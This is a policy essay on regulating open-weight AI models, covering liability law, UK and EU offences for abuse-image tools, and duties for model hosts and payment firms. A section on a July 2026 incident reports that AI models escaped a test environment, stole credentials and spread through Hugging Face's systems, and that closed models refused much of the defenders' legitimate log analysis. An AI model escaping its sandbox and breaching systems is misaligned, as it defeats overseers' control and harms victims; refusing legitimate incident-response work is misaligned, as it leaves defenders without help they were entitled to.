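
On 20 July 2026 the news site Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration had repeatedly considered restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Four days later 77 organisations published a letter defending open weights, according to PPC Land. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI.

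Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) first argues on economic grounds that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own, create competition among suppliers, and let customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one provider. On safety, the signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', outsiders can find flaws in models they can inspect, and relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask for wider access to computing power, shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions".

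Many signatories would profit from this policy. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and cloud companies such as Amazon rent those chips out. Their interest helps explain why the letter emphasizes business customers, though it doesn't make the arguments wrong. The signatories don't discuss hobbyists or who should pay when a released model causes harm. Anthropic, which did not sign, disputed the assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

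### What open weights have made possible

There is good evidence that access to model weights helps researchers. Nobel and colleagues cite research teams that used open-weight models to study mathematical reasoning, medical errors and new materials. Such work often requires direct access to the weights, which companies with closed models seldom allow. Some of the models came from groups with little revenue, such as EleutherAI, which began as a volunteer collective and released the GPT-Neo models. Criminals built a tool for writing malware and phishing emails on GPT-J, another EleutherAI model. On the view that misuse deserves punishment, the people who built and used that tool were to blame, and punishing EleutherAI would have discouraged the research too.

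Local control matters most to organisations with confidential data. Meta's Llama 3.1 matched leading closed models at suggesting possible diagnoses for difficult cases from a Boston teaching hospital, and a hospital can run it without sending patient records to another company. According to The Decoder's report on an assessment by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), nobody else can alter or switch off a model that an organisation hosts itself. AISI weighed these benefits against what it called "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

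On defence, Stout argues that a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices, but free local models could cheaply check for phishing and review security logs. This is a forecast, though an incident in July 2026 provided some direct evidence.

### How Hugging Face used an open model for defence

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an intrusion into the company's systems. A malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded data. An autonomous AI system then gained control of a machine, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread to several internal computer clusters over a weekend. When it published the disclosure, Hugging Face did not yet know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into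 Hugging Face's systems.

To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face's staff needed AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models. Because the log was full of real attack commands, the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) reported that these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which, according to a later Hugging Face report, "refused a large part of that work". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials were sent outside the company.

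This is strong evidence that defenders sometimes need a capable model they control. A ban on open weights would not have prevented the attack, which came from a leading laboratory's own models, and it could have slowed the response. But Hugging Face expressly declined to treat the episode as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, suggested that providers offer verified incident responders a way past the safeguards, with a self-hosted model as a backup. Such access would have solved the problem of refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send its credentials to an outside provider.

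GLM-5.2 is also a weak example for defending hobbyists, because a company trained and released it. Hugging Face's investigators didn't need a copy with its safeguards removed. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks it was given. The lack of refusals that helped the investigators would help an attacker just as much.

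### When the misuser cannot pay either

The threat of punishment can fail to deter misuse for the same reason it can fail to deter releases, which is that the expected sanction is too small. Suppose a fraudster has EUR 20,000 in savings and values avoiding a year in prison at EUR 50,000. If the chance of punishment is one in fifty, the threat of losing the savings and serving the year amounts to an expected sanction of EUR 1,400, so a fraud that brings in EUR 5,000 is still worth committing. Someone who runs the model at home leaves no record with an AI company, and the victims may never recover their money.

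Defenders of this view can reply that fraud leaves more clues than an upload does, because there is a victim who complains and a payment to trace. Courts also imprison people for fraud far more readily than for publishing a file. Penalising the releaser would not make fraudsters easier to catch. It would help only if it kept the model from them, which is unlikely once copies are circulating. The reply is weaker for abuse that involves no payment, such as making sexual images of a classmate, where the victim may not know who did it.

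### Harm too large to punish afterwards

No punishment would be adequate for a biological attack that killed thousands, and the threat of punishment would not deter an attacker who expected to die. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may fail if models well behind the frontier become able to help people make biological weapons. They say they have no "very good answer" for regulating those models. Strict limits on who may possess or use them would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between governments. They suggest spending heavily to make critical infrastructure more resilient and using frontier models to help defend it.

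The security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have taken a similar position on hacking. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets their June 2026 call to action as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from criminals, so organisations must prepare. Preparation is a reasonable response to hacking because software companies can issue fixes within days. It is much less reassuring for biology, where developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer.

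### A gap of months

Entity-based regulation made most sense when only a few large companies had dangerous capabilities. Open models now follow closely behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at about three months in October 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI put the average since January at four months. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 that July, Stout took it as a sign that the gap may be measured in quarters rather than years.

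The gap in hacking ability is somewhat wider. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it was four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months on 16 October 2026, but the two organisations used different tests, so the later figure does not show that the gap has widened since. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3, an open model, could build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, which many hobbyists could afford.

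A rule that covers only the largest developers therefore gives defenders a few months before anyone can download models with similar abilities. Defenders can use the best closed models in that time to find and repair weaknesses, provided the repairs reach users quickly. The industry signatories add that restrictions could drive innovation overseas. The two leading open models that AISI tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are already Chinese, so a ban on American releases would not stop their developers from publishing. This is a good argument against a national ban, but it is less reassuring about what happens when an open model from any country can help someone cause mass casualties.

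### Releases they would still restrict

Buytaert would let a government block a release if clear evidence showed both that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of sending people to another country or supplier. Ordinary fraud and abuse would not qualify. In July 2026 Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, but expected that one eventually would.

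Nobel and colleagues would go further and penalise reckless releases of high-risk components, which could include a hobbyist's copy of a very capable model with its safeguards removed. The industry signatories named no release they would restrict. They asked for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which for a catastrophic risk could mean waiting until after the catastrophe to act.

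Buytaert's second condition would rarely apply to someone who modifies a model that is already public. If others can make or find a similar copy within days, blocking one uploader barely reduces the danger. The condition applies most strongly before the first release of a highly capable model, when the original developer still has the only copy.

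## The case for holding releasers personally liable

Releasers decide whether to publish a model, so there is a case for holding them personally liable for the results. Victims can sue for damages, though a releaser without money may be no more able to pay damages than a fine. Prosecutors can seek a prison sentence, which people fear whether or not they own anything. Britain recently created two offences that carry prison sentences for people who make or supply certain image-generating tools.

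### Giving a model away is no defence

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that many people revive charitable immunity when they assume that nobody can sue an open-source developer over something the developer gave away. Under that discredited doctrine, American courts refused to let injured people sue hospitals, churches and other charities. Courts adopted it in the nineteenth century, partly to keep donors' money for the purposes the donors had chosen. A federal appeals court rejected it in 1942, when an injured nurse sued a hospital run by Georgetown College, and most states abandoned it over the following decades. In Choi's view, a free model, like a charity hospital, may do a great deal of good, but the usual reasons for requiring providers to take care still apply.

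In an earlier article, *Tainted Source Code* (2025), Choi compares donated code with donated food and blood. Judges deciding liability gave no weight to the fact that the food or blood was donated. Legislatures later added only limited safe harbours. A 1996 federal statute, for example, protects people who donate apparently wholesome food in good faith unless they are grossly negligent or cause harm on purpose. A similar rule for models could protect a student who tested a model and described it honestly, while still allowing lawsuits against someone who recklessly published a dangerous one.

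Some releasers already have partial protection. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields unpaid volunteers at nonprofits, but not the nonprofits themselves, from most claims of ordinary negligence. A volunteer who helps a registered charity train a model may therefore face less liability than a hobbyist who releases the same model alone. Open-source licences usually disclaim all liability, but a disclaimer binds at most the person who accepted the licence, not a stranger whom a downloader later defrauds.

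The comparison with food is imperfect because spoiled food injures the person who eats it, whereas most of the feared harm from open-weight models comes from people who deliberately use them against others. Courts are much more hesitant to hold one person liable for another's crime. Choi's argument removes a supposed immunity, but an injured person must still prove the rest of the case.

### What a plaintiff must prove

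Ketan Ramakrishnan, who proposed entity-based regulation with Dean Ball, also defends negligence as the main basis for suing developers of general-purpose models (*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*). To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates.

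Suppose a fraudster uses the student's modified language model to cheat a pensioner out of EUR 40,000, and the pensioner sues the student. The first difficulty is that courts hearing negligence claims readily compensate people for physical injury and damaged property but are reluctant to do so for purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts allow claims for economic or emotional injury when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. That would help someone whom an AI agent had deceived on its own initiative, but it would less clearly help the pensioner, because a human planned the fraud and the model only wrote the messages.

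The pensioner must then show that the student was careless. The standard of care isn't lower for defendants with little money, so negligence can require precautions that they would rationally skip under strict liability. Suppose EUR 1,500 worth of testing would cut the chance of a EUR 1 million harm from 10% to 5%. A hobbyist with EUR 20,000 would rationally skip it under strict liability, because it would save only EUR 1,000 in expected payments. A court deciding negligence would compare the cost of testing with the EUR 50,000 of expected harm it would prevent.

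Under negligence, a court can also weigh the good a release does for other people. Ramakrishnan considers this an advantage over strict liability, which would make developers pay for all the harm even though others receive much of the benefit. This matters especially for releasers who earn nothing. But Ramakrishnan also stresses that publishing weights releases any capabilities the model's safeguards had suppressed. A releaser who knows this cannot easily claim that the removal of those safeguards was unforeseeable.

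Causation is probably the hardest part to prove. The pensioner must link the fraudulent messages to the student's version of the model, even though strangers have compressed it, blended it with other models and renamed it. The student can also argue that the fraudster would otherwise have used one of many similar models. Even if the pensioner overcomes both problems, a court may decide that the fraudster's deliberate crime is too remote from the student's mistake.

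Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine that would ease one of these burdens. If a model behaved in a way that closely resembled a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety, a plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. This would be most useful when the model malfunctions, rather than when it works as intended for someone who misuses it, such as a fraudster who asks for a persuasive letter.

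Products liability, which can make a seller pay for a defective product without proof of carelessness, is a poor fit for free releases. Ramakrishnan lists open-source release among the activities that are hard to fit within its scope. The American rules generally apply to people in the business of selling or distributing products, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, covers software but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds a hobbyist's model into a paid product can be liable under the directive even when the hobbyist is not.

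Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability also discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, because their findings may later help a plaintiff. A large company may test anyway to protect its reputation or satisfy customers, but a hobbyist who doesn't test or keep records saves effort and leaves less evidence. Partly for this reason, Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' precautions before a release.

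### Why a judgment may go uncollected

Suppose the pensioner has a 30% chance of winning, and the student has EUR 20,000 that a court could take. The claim is then worth at most EUR 6,000 (0.3 × 20,000), however much the pensioner lost. A lawyer working for a third of the winnings could expect at most EUR 2,000, so few would take a case that needs expert witnesses and might last years.

Low wealth therefore weakens civil liability in two ways. It limits what a losing defendant pays, as it does with fines, and it makes a lawsuit less likely. In the formula p × min(F, W), the chance of punishment p falls along with the defendant's wealth W when private plaintiffs do the enforcing. A public prosecutor can bring a case even against a defendant with too little money to be worth suing.

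A plaintiff who wins may still collect little. American bankruptcy law generally lets an individual discharge a debt for negligence, though not one for a willful and malicious injury. Collecting from an anonymous uploader is harder still, because the plaintiff must pay to identify them, perhaps through a court order against the host, before learning whether the uploader has any assets.

Universities can usually pay damages, and employers are generally liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, though students are often not employees. Lawsuits would therefore probably put most pressure on universities and established nonprofits, which already have ethics boards and lawyers, and very little on people who anonymously publish models with their safeguards removed. According to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Pannick told the House of Lords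 in March 2026 that civil claims could supplement regulatory and criminal sanctions, but he was referring to claims against providers of online services, which are more likely to have assets to lose.

### Britain's offence for child-abuse image generators

The bill that Lord Pannick was debating became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* when it received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. Section 72 creates an offence aimed at AI models modified to produce images of child sexual abuse. Making, possessing or distributing such images was already illegal in the United Kingdom, even when AI generated them, but the modified models were legal. According to the government's factsheet on the Act, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse imagery, discovered an anonymous web page with links to models featuring the likenesses of 128 named victims. Some offenders sell their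 models at a considerable profit, but others may have no revenue that a regulator could measure.

The offence covers anyone who makes or adapts a "thing" for use in creating abuse images or facilitating their creation. It also covers anyone who possesses, supplies or offers to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. "Thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which is broad enough to include a file of model weights. Because the offence extends to facilitating, it can cover a model adapter even though the adapter produces nothing until a user loads it onto a base model.

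Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone used the model to make an image, that a victim suffered a loss, or that the releaser made money. This avoids the causation problems that would probably defeat the pensioner's claim. It also lets the police act before the model spreads widely, if they find it in time.

Someone who possessed or supplied the model has a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. Because the accused must prove this, a person who republishes a file without reading its description takes a risk. The defence does not apply to making or adapting a model, where liability depends on the model's purpose. Other defences cover someone who received the model unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, and work to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The Act also lets ministers authorise organisations to hold such models for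 testing. Hosts have separate, conditional protection.

The maximum sentence is five years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both. A sentence of at least 12 months also makes the offender subject to the notification rules usually known as the sex offenders register. If a year in prison is as bad as losing EUR 50,000, adding a five-year sentence to a fine that takes all the named hobbyist's savings would raise their expected sanction from EUR 2,000 to EUR 27,000. The anonymous uploader has a one in a hundred chance of being punished, so their expected sanction would rise from EUR 200 to EUR 2,700. Courts seldom impose the maximum, so the real figures would usually be lower.

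A British national who commits the offence abroad can be tried in England and Wales as if they had committed it there. The same applies to companies and unincorporated associations formed under UK law. The rule does not cover a foreign hobbyist who uploads a model from another country to a foreign host, so British prosecutors would have to argue that part of the offence happened in Britain.

Under the Act, if an organisation commits the offence with the consent or connivance of a director, manager or similar officer, that person is also guilty. In an unincorporated association, which has no legal existence apart from its members, this applies to anyone who exercises management functions. Volunteers who train a model together could form such an association, although a few strangers in a chat room might be too loosely organised to count.

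Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has no automatic start date. The Secretary of State decides when it takes effect, while Scotland and Northern Ireland set their own dates for parallel offences. The official text still listed all three offences as not yet in force in late August 2026, so nobody could have been charged under them by then. Once they take effect, a person who made a model earlier would not be guilty of making it but could be guilty of still possessing it.

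### The offence for intimate-image tools

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* deals with tools that create fake intimate images of adults, often called nudification tools. In the definition reproduced by Kangs Solicitors, a "purported intimate image" is one that appears to be a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state. Creating such an image without the person's consent, or asking someone else to, has been a separate offence since 6 February 2026 under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*.

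| | Child-abuse image generators | Intimate-image generators |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering | Making, adapting, supplying or offering |
| Test of purpose | Someone made or adapted the thing for creating abuse images | A reasonable person would consider that the accused made or supplied it for creating intimate images |
| Main defence for a releaser | No knowledge and no cause to suspect (possession and supply only) | All reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
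| Longest sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
| Where it applies | Throughout the UK, through parallel offences | England and Wales |
| Status | No start date by late August 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 |

A releaser cannot avoid the second offence just by denying bad intent, because the court asks how a reasonable person would see the release in all the circumstances. A model's name, its sample images and the forum where its author advertised it could all be evidence. Ministers intended the offence to be broad. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained that it covers apps, websites, AI models and bots, whether people use them to make consensual or non-consensual images. They described its targets as those who design, supply and "profit from" the tools, but the statute does not require profit.

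The defence of having taken all reasonable steps is easier for a hosted service to use than for someone who publishes model weights. A website can check that the person in a photograph has consented, block certain requests and close accounts. Someone who publishes weights has to take every step before release, knowing that users can undo some of them. A court might accept careful selection of training data as sufficient, or it might decide that the only reasonable step was not to publish.

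The Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), which contains guidance for police, on 15 October, more than three months after the offence took effect. On 2 December the Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026) listed the ban on nudification tools among the government's achievements without mentioning any prosecution. Any cases are therefore likely to be at an early stage.

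### Three releases under the new offences

Suppose a university group trains a general image model on a wide range of pictures and publishes the weights, knowing that a few of its thousands of users will try to make illegal images. Section 72 would not apply, because knowing this doesn't mean the group made the model for that use. The government's factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who optimise models specifically for abuse. The intimate-image offence probably wouldn't apply either, unless the group had promoted the model in a way that pointed to that use.

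By contrast, an uploader who publishes an adapter trained to produce abuse images has made it for the prohibited purpose, possesses it and supplies it. Everyone who knowingly downloads it commits the possession offence. The uploader cannot point to an innocent use, and the training material and description may prove the purpose without a confession. This is the clearest example of a law that can be enforced against a releaser with no revenue, provided the police can find them.

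Section 72 concerns images, which a large text model does not produce. If a hobbyist removes such a model's refusals, a prosecutor could argue that the model facilitates the images by helping someone write instructions for an image generator, but would have to show that the hobbyist adapted it for that purpose. The offence does not apply if the hobbyist says the aim was to stop the model refusing harmless questions and the model's description supports this. The model might also help other people commit fraud or break into computers, which neither British image offence covers.

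Some releases are harder to classify. An adapter that reproduces a famous actress's face could serve parody, film-making or sexual abuse. Under the intimate-image offence, a court would look at how the releaser presented it. An uploader who posts explicit samples would have a weaker defence than one who posts the same file with a plain portrait. A test based on purpose therefore gives dishonest releasers a reason to choose bland descriptions, which may make their models harder for casual abusers to find but do not make them less capable.

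While the bill was before the Lords, Lord Clement-Jones said it "remains silent on general-purpose models" that people can manipulate into producing the same images, Hansard reports. An explanatory note in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* made the same point in support of compulsory risk assessments. An earlier version of that idea, described in Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), would have required online services, including generative AI services, to assess how likely their systems were to help create abuse material and report the results to Ofcom, the communications regulator, or the National Crime Agency. Such a duty makes sense for a company running a chatbot, but it would do less about a hobbyist who uploads weights to somebody else's website and runs no service.

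### The European ban

The European Union has used its AI Act instead of creating a crime. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Omnibus has, since 2 December 2026, prohibited AI systems that produce sexually explicit material of people without their consent and systems that produce images of child sexual abuse. National authorities enforce the rules on AI systems, while the AI Office deals with general-purpose models.

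The AI Act exempts free and open-source AI systems from many of its rules, but not from the prohibitions in Article 5. A company that offers a nudification app for free is therefore in no better position than one that charges for it.

Hobbyists could also argue that they fall under the Act's exclusion of non-commercial supply, which may cover someone who posts a single tool with no business behind it. The Act also distinguishes a model from a system, which normally needs further components such as a user interface. A person who publishes only an adapter could argue that they have supplied part of a system and that whoever assembles the rest is responsible. Neither argument helps someone prosecuted under national criminal law for creating or sharing the images.

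The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is EUR 35 million or, for an undertaking (broadly, anyone carrying on an economic activity), 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small businesses, the maximum is whichever amount is lower. Oddly, a registered start-up with no turnover would therefore face a maximum fine of zero, while a private individual who was not an undertaking could nominally face EUR 35 million. For releasers without revenue, the British threat of prison is much stronger than either fine.

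### Extending purpose-based offences to hacking tools

Section 72 works because nobody outside crime prevention has a good reason to want a model built for child-abuse images. Security staff, though, use hacking tools such as password crackers and network scanners to find weaknesses before criminals do, and Hugging Face's investigators needed a model that would not refuse to analyse real attack commands.

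Britain's Parliament addressed this problem in 2006, when it added section 3A to the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The section makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply an article intending that someone use it to commit a computer crime. An article includes any program or data in electronic form, so model weights should qualify. The maximum sentence is two years. Under official guidance, prosecutors should consider whether the author developed the article solely for crime, whether suppliers sell it through legitimate channels, and how widely people use it for lawful work.

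Germany's equivalent, section 202c of its criminal code, covers programs whose purpose is to commit certain computer offences. Security professionals challenged it because they feared it would cover their tools. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court found that it does not cover dual-use programs. For it to apply, the author must have developed or modified the program intending to use it for crime, and there must be outward evidence of that intention.

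Under either law, a person who adapts a model to write ransomware and advertises it to criminals faces serious legal risk. A hobbyist who strips the safeguards from a general model and publishes it with a neutral description probably does not, even if that model is better at hacking. The law punishes releasing the narrower tool because its purpose is easier to prove, even though the more capable model may do more damage.

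Britain's statute also has a broader offence that could reach further, which is supplying an article believing that it is *likely* to help someone commit a computer crime. Suppose 10,000 people download a capable model and one in every 1,000 intends to hack with it. The chance that at least one of them has that intention exceeds 99.99%, so a releaser who understands the numbers must believe that some misuse is likely. For each downloader, though, the chance is 0.1%. The offence could cover almost every popular model with useful hacking skills, including those that defenders rely on, if a court considered all the downloads together, but almost none of them if it considered each downloader separately.

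A narrower offence could test for purpose and, failing that, for reasonable precautions, as the intimate-image law does. If a reasonable person would regard the model as a hacking tool, its releaser would have to prove that they had taken steps against criminal use, such as limiting early access to verified security teams. This would still be hard to apply to open weights, because an approved recipient can pass them on. It would at least distinguish a releaser who gave defenders time to prepare from one who uploaded the model for anyone to download.

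### Biological tools

Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 is a stricter precedent. It forbids developing or keeping biological agents and toxins of a type and in a quantity that has no justification for peaceful purposes, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. This test allows a laboratory to keep small amounts for vaccine research, and it doesn't need a list of banned substances, which would soon be out of date. Model weights are neither biological agents nor toxins, so a legislature would have to extend the test to cover them.

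An offence could apply only to adaptations that have no peaceful justification. That would cover a model somebody had deliberately specialised for making weapons. But a model that predicts how a virus might change can help design a vaccine as well as a more dangerous virus, and a university group could publish one for good reasons. The offence would not apply to that group, however great the danger. Someone planning mass murder already faces life imprisonment, and another offence is unlikely to deter them.

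For harm on this scale, the stronger case is for punishing recklessness, where a releaser knew of a serious and unjustified risk and published anyway. Nobel and colleagues want the law to penalise something close to this, the reckless distribution of high-risk components. A recklessness standard would cover a researcher who ignored alarming test results, even if they meant no harm. Because it would not cover a hobbyist who had never run the tests, the law would also have to require testing before release and punish people who skipped it.

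## The case for acting through model hosts and payment firms

An anonymous uploader can ignore a duty to test a model as easily as a fine. But the uploader still has to put the files somewhere, usually with a model host that has income and that a regulator can find. Anyone who wants to charge for a model also needs a firm to process the payments. A government could therefore put duties on these companies and let them deal with the releaser.

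### When to make a third party responsible

The American legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out the theory of gatekeeper liability in a 1986 article, *Gatekeepers*. A gatekeeper is someone who can prevent another person's wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate, such as an accountant who will not sign false accounts. Gatekeeper liability penalises those who cooperate. Kraakman thought this was likely to work only if the misconduct is serious and no practicable penalty deters the wrongdoers themselves; the gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it; they can stop it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoers have; and the law can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

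Dangerous releases by people without money meet the condition about penalties, because fines don't deter people who can't pay them. Hosts also have little incentive to block these releases, since a popular upload brings them visitors while strangers suffer most of the harm. How reliably a host can prevent a release depends on how easily the uploader can find another host. Detection is the hardest condition to meet. An accountant can check a company's books against receipts, but a host has to run a model or trust the uploader's description to learn what it does.

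A host that is liable for bad models also has a reason to remove good ones. Let q be the chance that a model is unlawful, L what the host would lose by keeping an unlawful model, and v what it earns from keeping this one. The host does best to remove the model when:

q × L > v

If a host faces EUR 50,000 in liability for keeping an unlawful model up and gains only EUR 5 from keeping a model up, it has a financial reason to remove any model with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of being unlawful. Nearly everything it removes could therefore be harmless. The host doesn't count the model's value to the people who download it, and an uploader who earns nothing from the model is unlikely to sue to have it restored.

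Legislatures usually give hosts a safe harbour, under which a host is not liable for a model until it knows what the model is. The host therefore need not delete files on mere suspicion, but it also has no legal reason to look for bad ones.

### Why hosts are within reach

Hugging Face is the largest model host. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for about $12.93 billion, and said that Hugging Face had more than 18 million users and 3 million models. The deal needs regulatory approval and has not closed. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected date. In late October the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B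 Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

Hugging Face can pay a fine with or without Nvidia. A EUR 15 million fine is little more than a thousandth of the purchase price, so a larger one would deter it further.

Model developers have their own reason to look to hosts for help. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, points out that many safety procedures assume a degree of control that passes to downstream parties once the weights are public. Hosts are more organised than most of those parties.

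Relying on one host is risky because its mistakes affect millions of people at once. Nvidia's chip business also gives it a reason to resist strict gatekeeping, and Huang has promised that the platform will keep supporting models "from every model builder". Nvidia warned investors in its filing on the deal that government restrictions on open-source models could affect the platform, according to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026).

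### What a host can do

Users accept a host's content rules when they open an account, so the host can enforce those rules under contract without showing that anyone broke the law. Hugging Face's rules allow it to remove content and suspend accounts, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, which quotes the version in force in August 2026. Before uploading, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that others could use the content to generate child-abuse or pro-terror material.

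Most hosts learn of violations through notices. A user reports a model, a moderator checks it against the rules, and the host keeps, labels or removes it. Under Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository (the page that holds a model's files) opens a public discussion. This lets others check the complaint, but it also warns the uploader and may draw attention to the model. Copyright complaints follow a more formal process, in which the copyright owner sends a takedown notice, the uploader can send a counter-notice, and the owner then has 14 US business days to take legal action.

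Gated downloads require users to sign in, accept conditions and sometimes wait for approval. This can keep out casual abusers and leaves a record of who took a copy. At Hugging Face, however, the uploader sets up the gate and decides whom to admit, so gating offers little protection if the uploader is the problem. Anyone who is approved can also republish the files.

A host could instead check uploaders' identities. In the earlier example, the anonymous uploader had a one-in-a-hundred chance of punishment and EUR 20,000 to lose, for an expected sanction of EUR 200. If an identity check raised the chance to one in ten, the expected sanction would rise to EUR 2,000, the same as for the named hobbyist. Checks would cost the host money and would deter people with good reasons for anonymity, such as a researcher whose government dislikes the work. The host could limit both problems by checking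 only people who upload modified versions of very capable models. A determined uploader could still borrow or buy someone else's identity.

A host can block exact copies of a removed model file by comparing hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from a file. Identical files produce the same hash, so the host can keep a list of hashes from removed models and reject any match. But changing a single number in the weights produces a completely different hash, so the list misses altered copies, including compressed and blended versions.

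Delisting is the mildest measure. The host leaves the model up but drops it from search results and recommendations. People with the link can still download it, so researchers keep their access, and delisting a model by mistake does less damage than removing it. Delisting works best against casual browsers and hardly at all against a forum whose members share links.

### How payment firms apply pressure

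A website that takes card payments needs an account with a payment processor or bank, which connects it to networks such as Visa and Mastercard. The networks set rules on what merchants may sell and can fine the bank if a merchant breaks them. The bank then demands changes from the merchant or closes its account. Banks also share lists of merchants they have dropped, so a site that loses one account may struggle to open another.

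Acting through model hosts and payment firms can be faster than going to court. Pressure from payment firms contributed to Civitai's 2025 ban on models of real people. But the target has few safeguards, because a bank can drop a customer without a hearing or proof of an offence. Governments may also be tempted to use payment firms to do what they could not do by law. In 2015 an American appeals court ordered an Illinois sheriff to stop pressing Visa and Mastercard to cut off a classified advertising site.

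Pressure from payment firms doesn't work where no money changes hands. A hobbyist who gives a model away has no merchant account to lose. A volunteer-run host that relies on donated storage, or a network in which downloaders share files with each other, may not need card payments. Hugging Face sells subscriptions and computing time, but a large owner could keep it running without that revenue.

Payment firms have more power over people who build paid services on free models than over those who release the models. A 2025 study of such services by Lin, Li and colleagues found 52 websites running on models without effective safeguards. About 71% of them charged through credits or subscriptions. One erotic role-play service had more than 14,000 active users and sold memberships for $19.99 to $99.99 a month. Closing its merchant account would hurt the operator, but the person who released the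 underlying model would lose nothing.

### What the law requires of hosts

Britain's offence for child-abuse image generators covers anyone who possesses or supplies such a model, which could make every host an offender. Section 46B, which the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserts into older legislation, prevents this by exempting hosts that store users' files, on two conditions. The host must not have known, when the user provided the file, that it was or contained an abuse-image generator, and must have promptly removed or disabled the file on finding out. The exemption does not apply if the user was acting under the host's authority or control, so a company cannot use it for a model that its own staff uploaded.

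This test is more lenient than the one for individuals. A person who republishes the model must prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was, whereas a host is protected unless it actually knew. A host that ignores suspicious file names could therefore be less exposed to liability than one that investigates and then is slow to act. Section 46B also protects companies that merely carry data or store temporary copies to speed up delivery, each under its own conditions. The Act's crime-prevention defence should let a host's moderators examine a suspected file.

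The European Union applies a similar idea to illegal content in general. Under its Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for what users store if it has no actual knowledge that the material is illegal and acts quickly once it does. A notice counts as knowledge if a careful host could see that the material is illegal without a detailed legal examination. The Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor, and it requires hosts to give uploaders reasons for a removal. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, so they suit hosts that have revenue.

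The European rule applies only to illegal content. A model built to produce child-abuse images will usually qualify, but a text model that no longer refuses requests is generally lawful, so a host can leave it up however many notices it receives. If the host's own rules forbid the model, as they may, the Act requires the host to apply them diligently, objectively and proportionately. A company that removes one model and keeps a nearly identical one could find that hard to justify.

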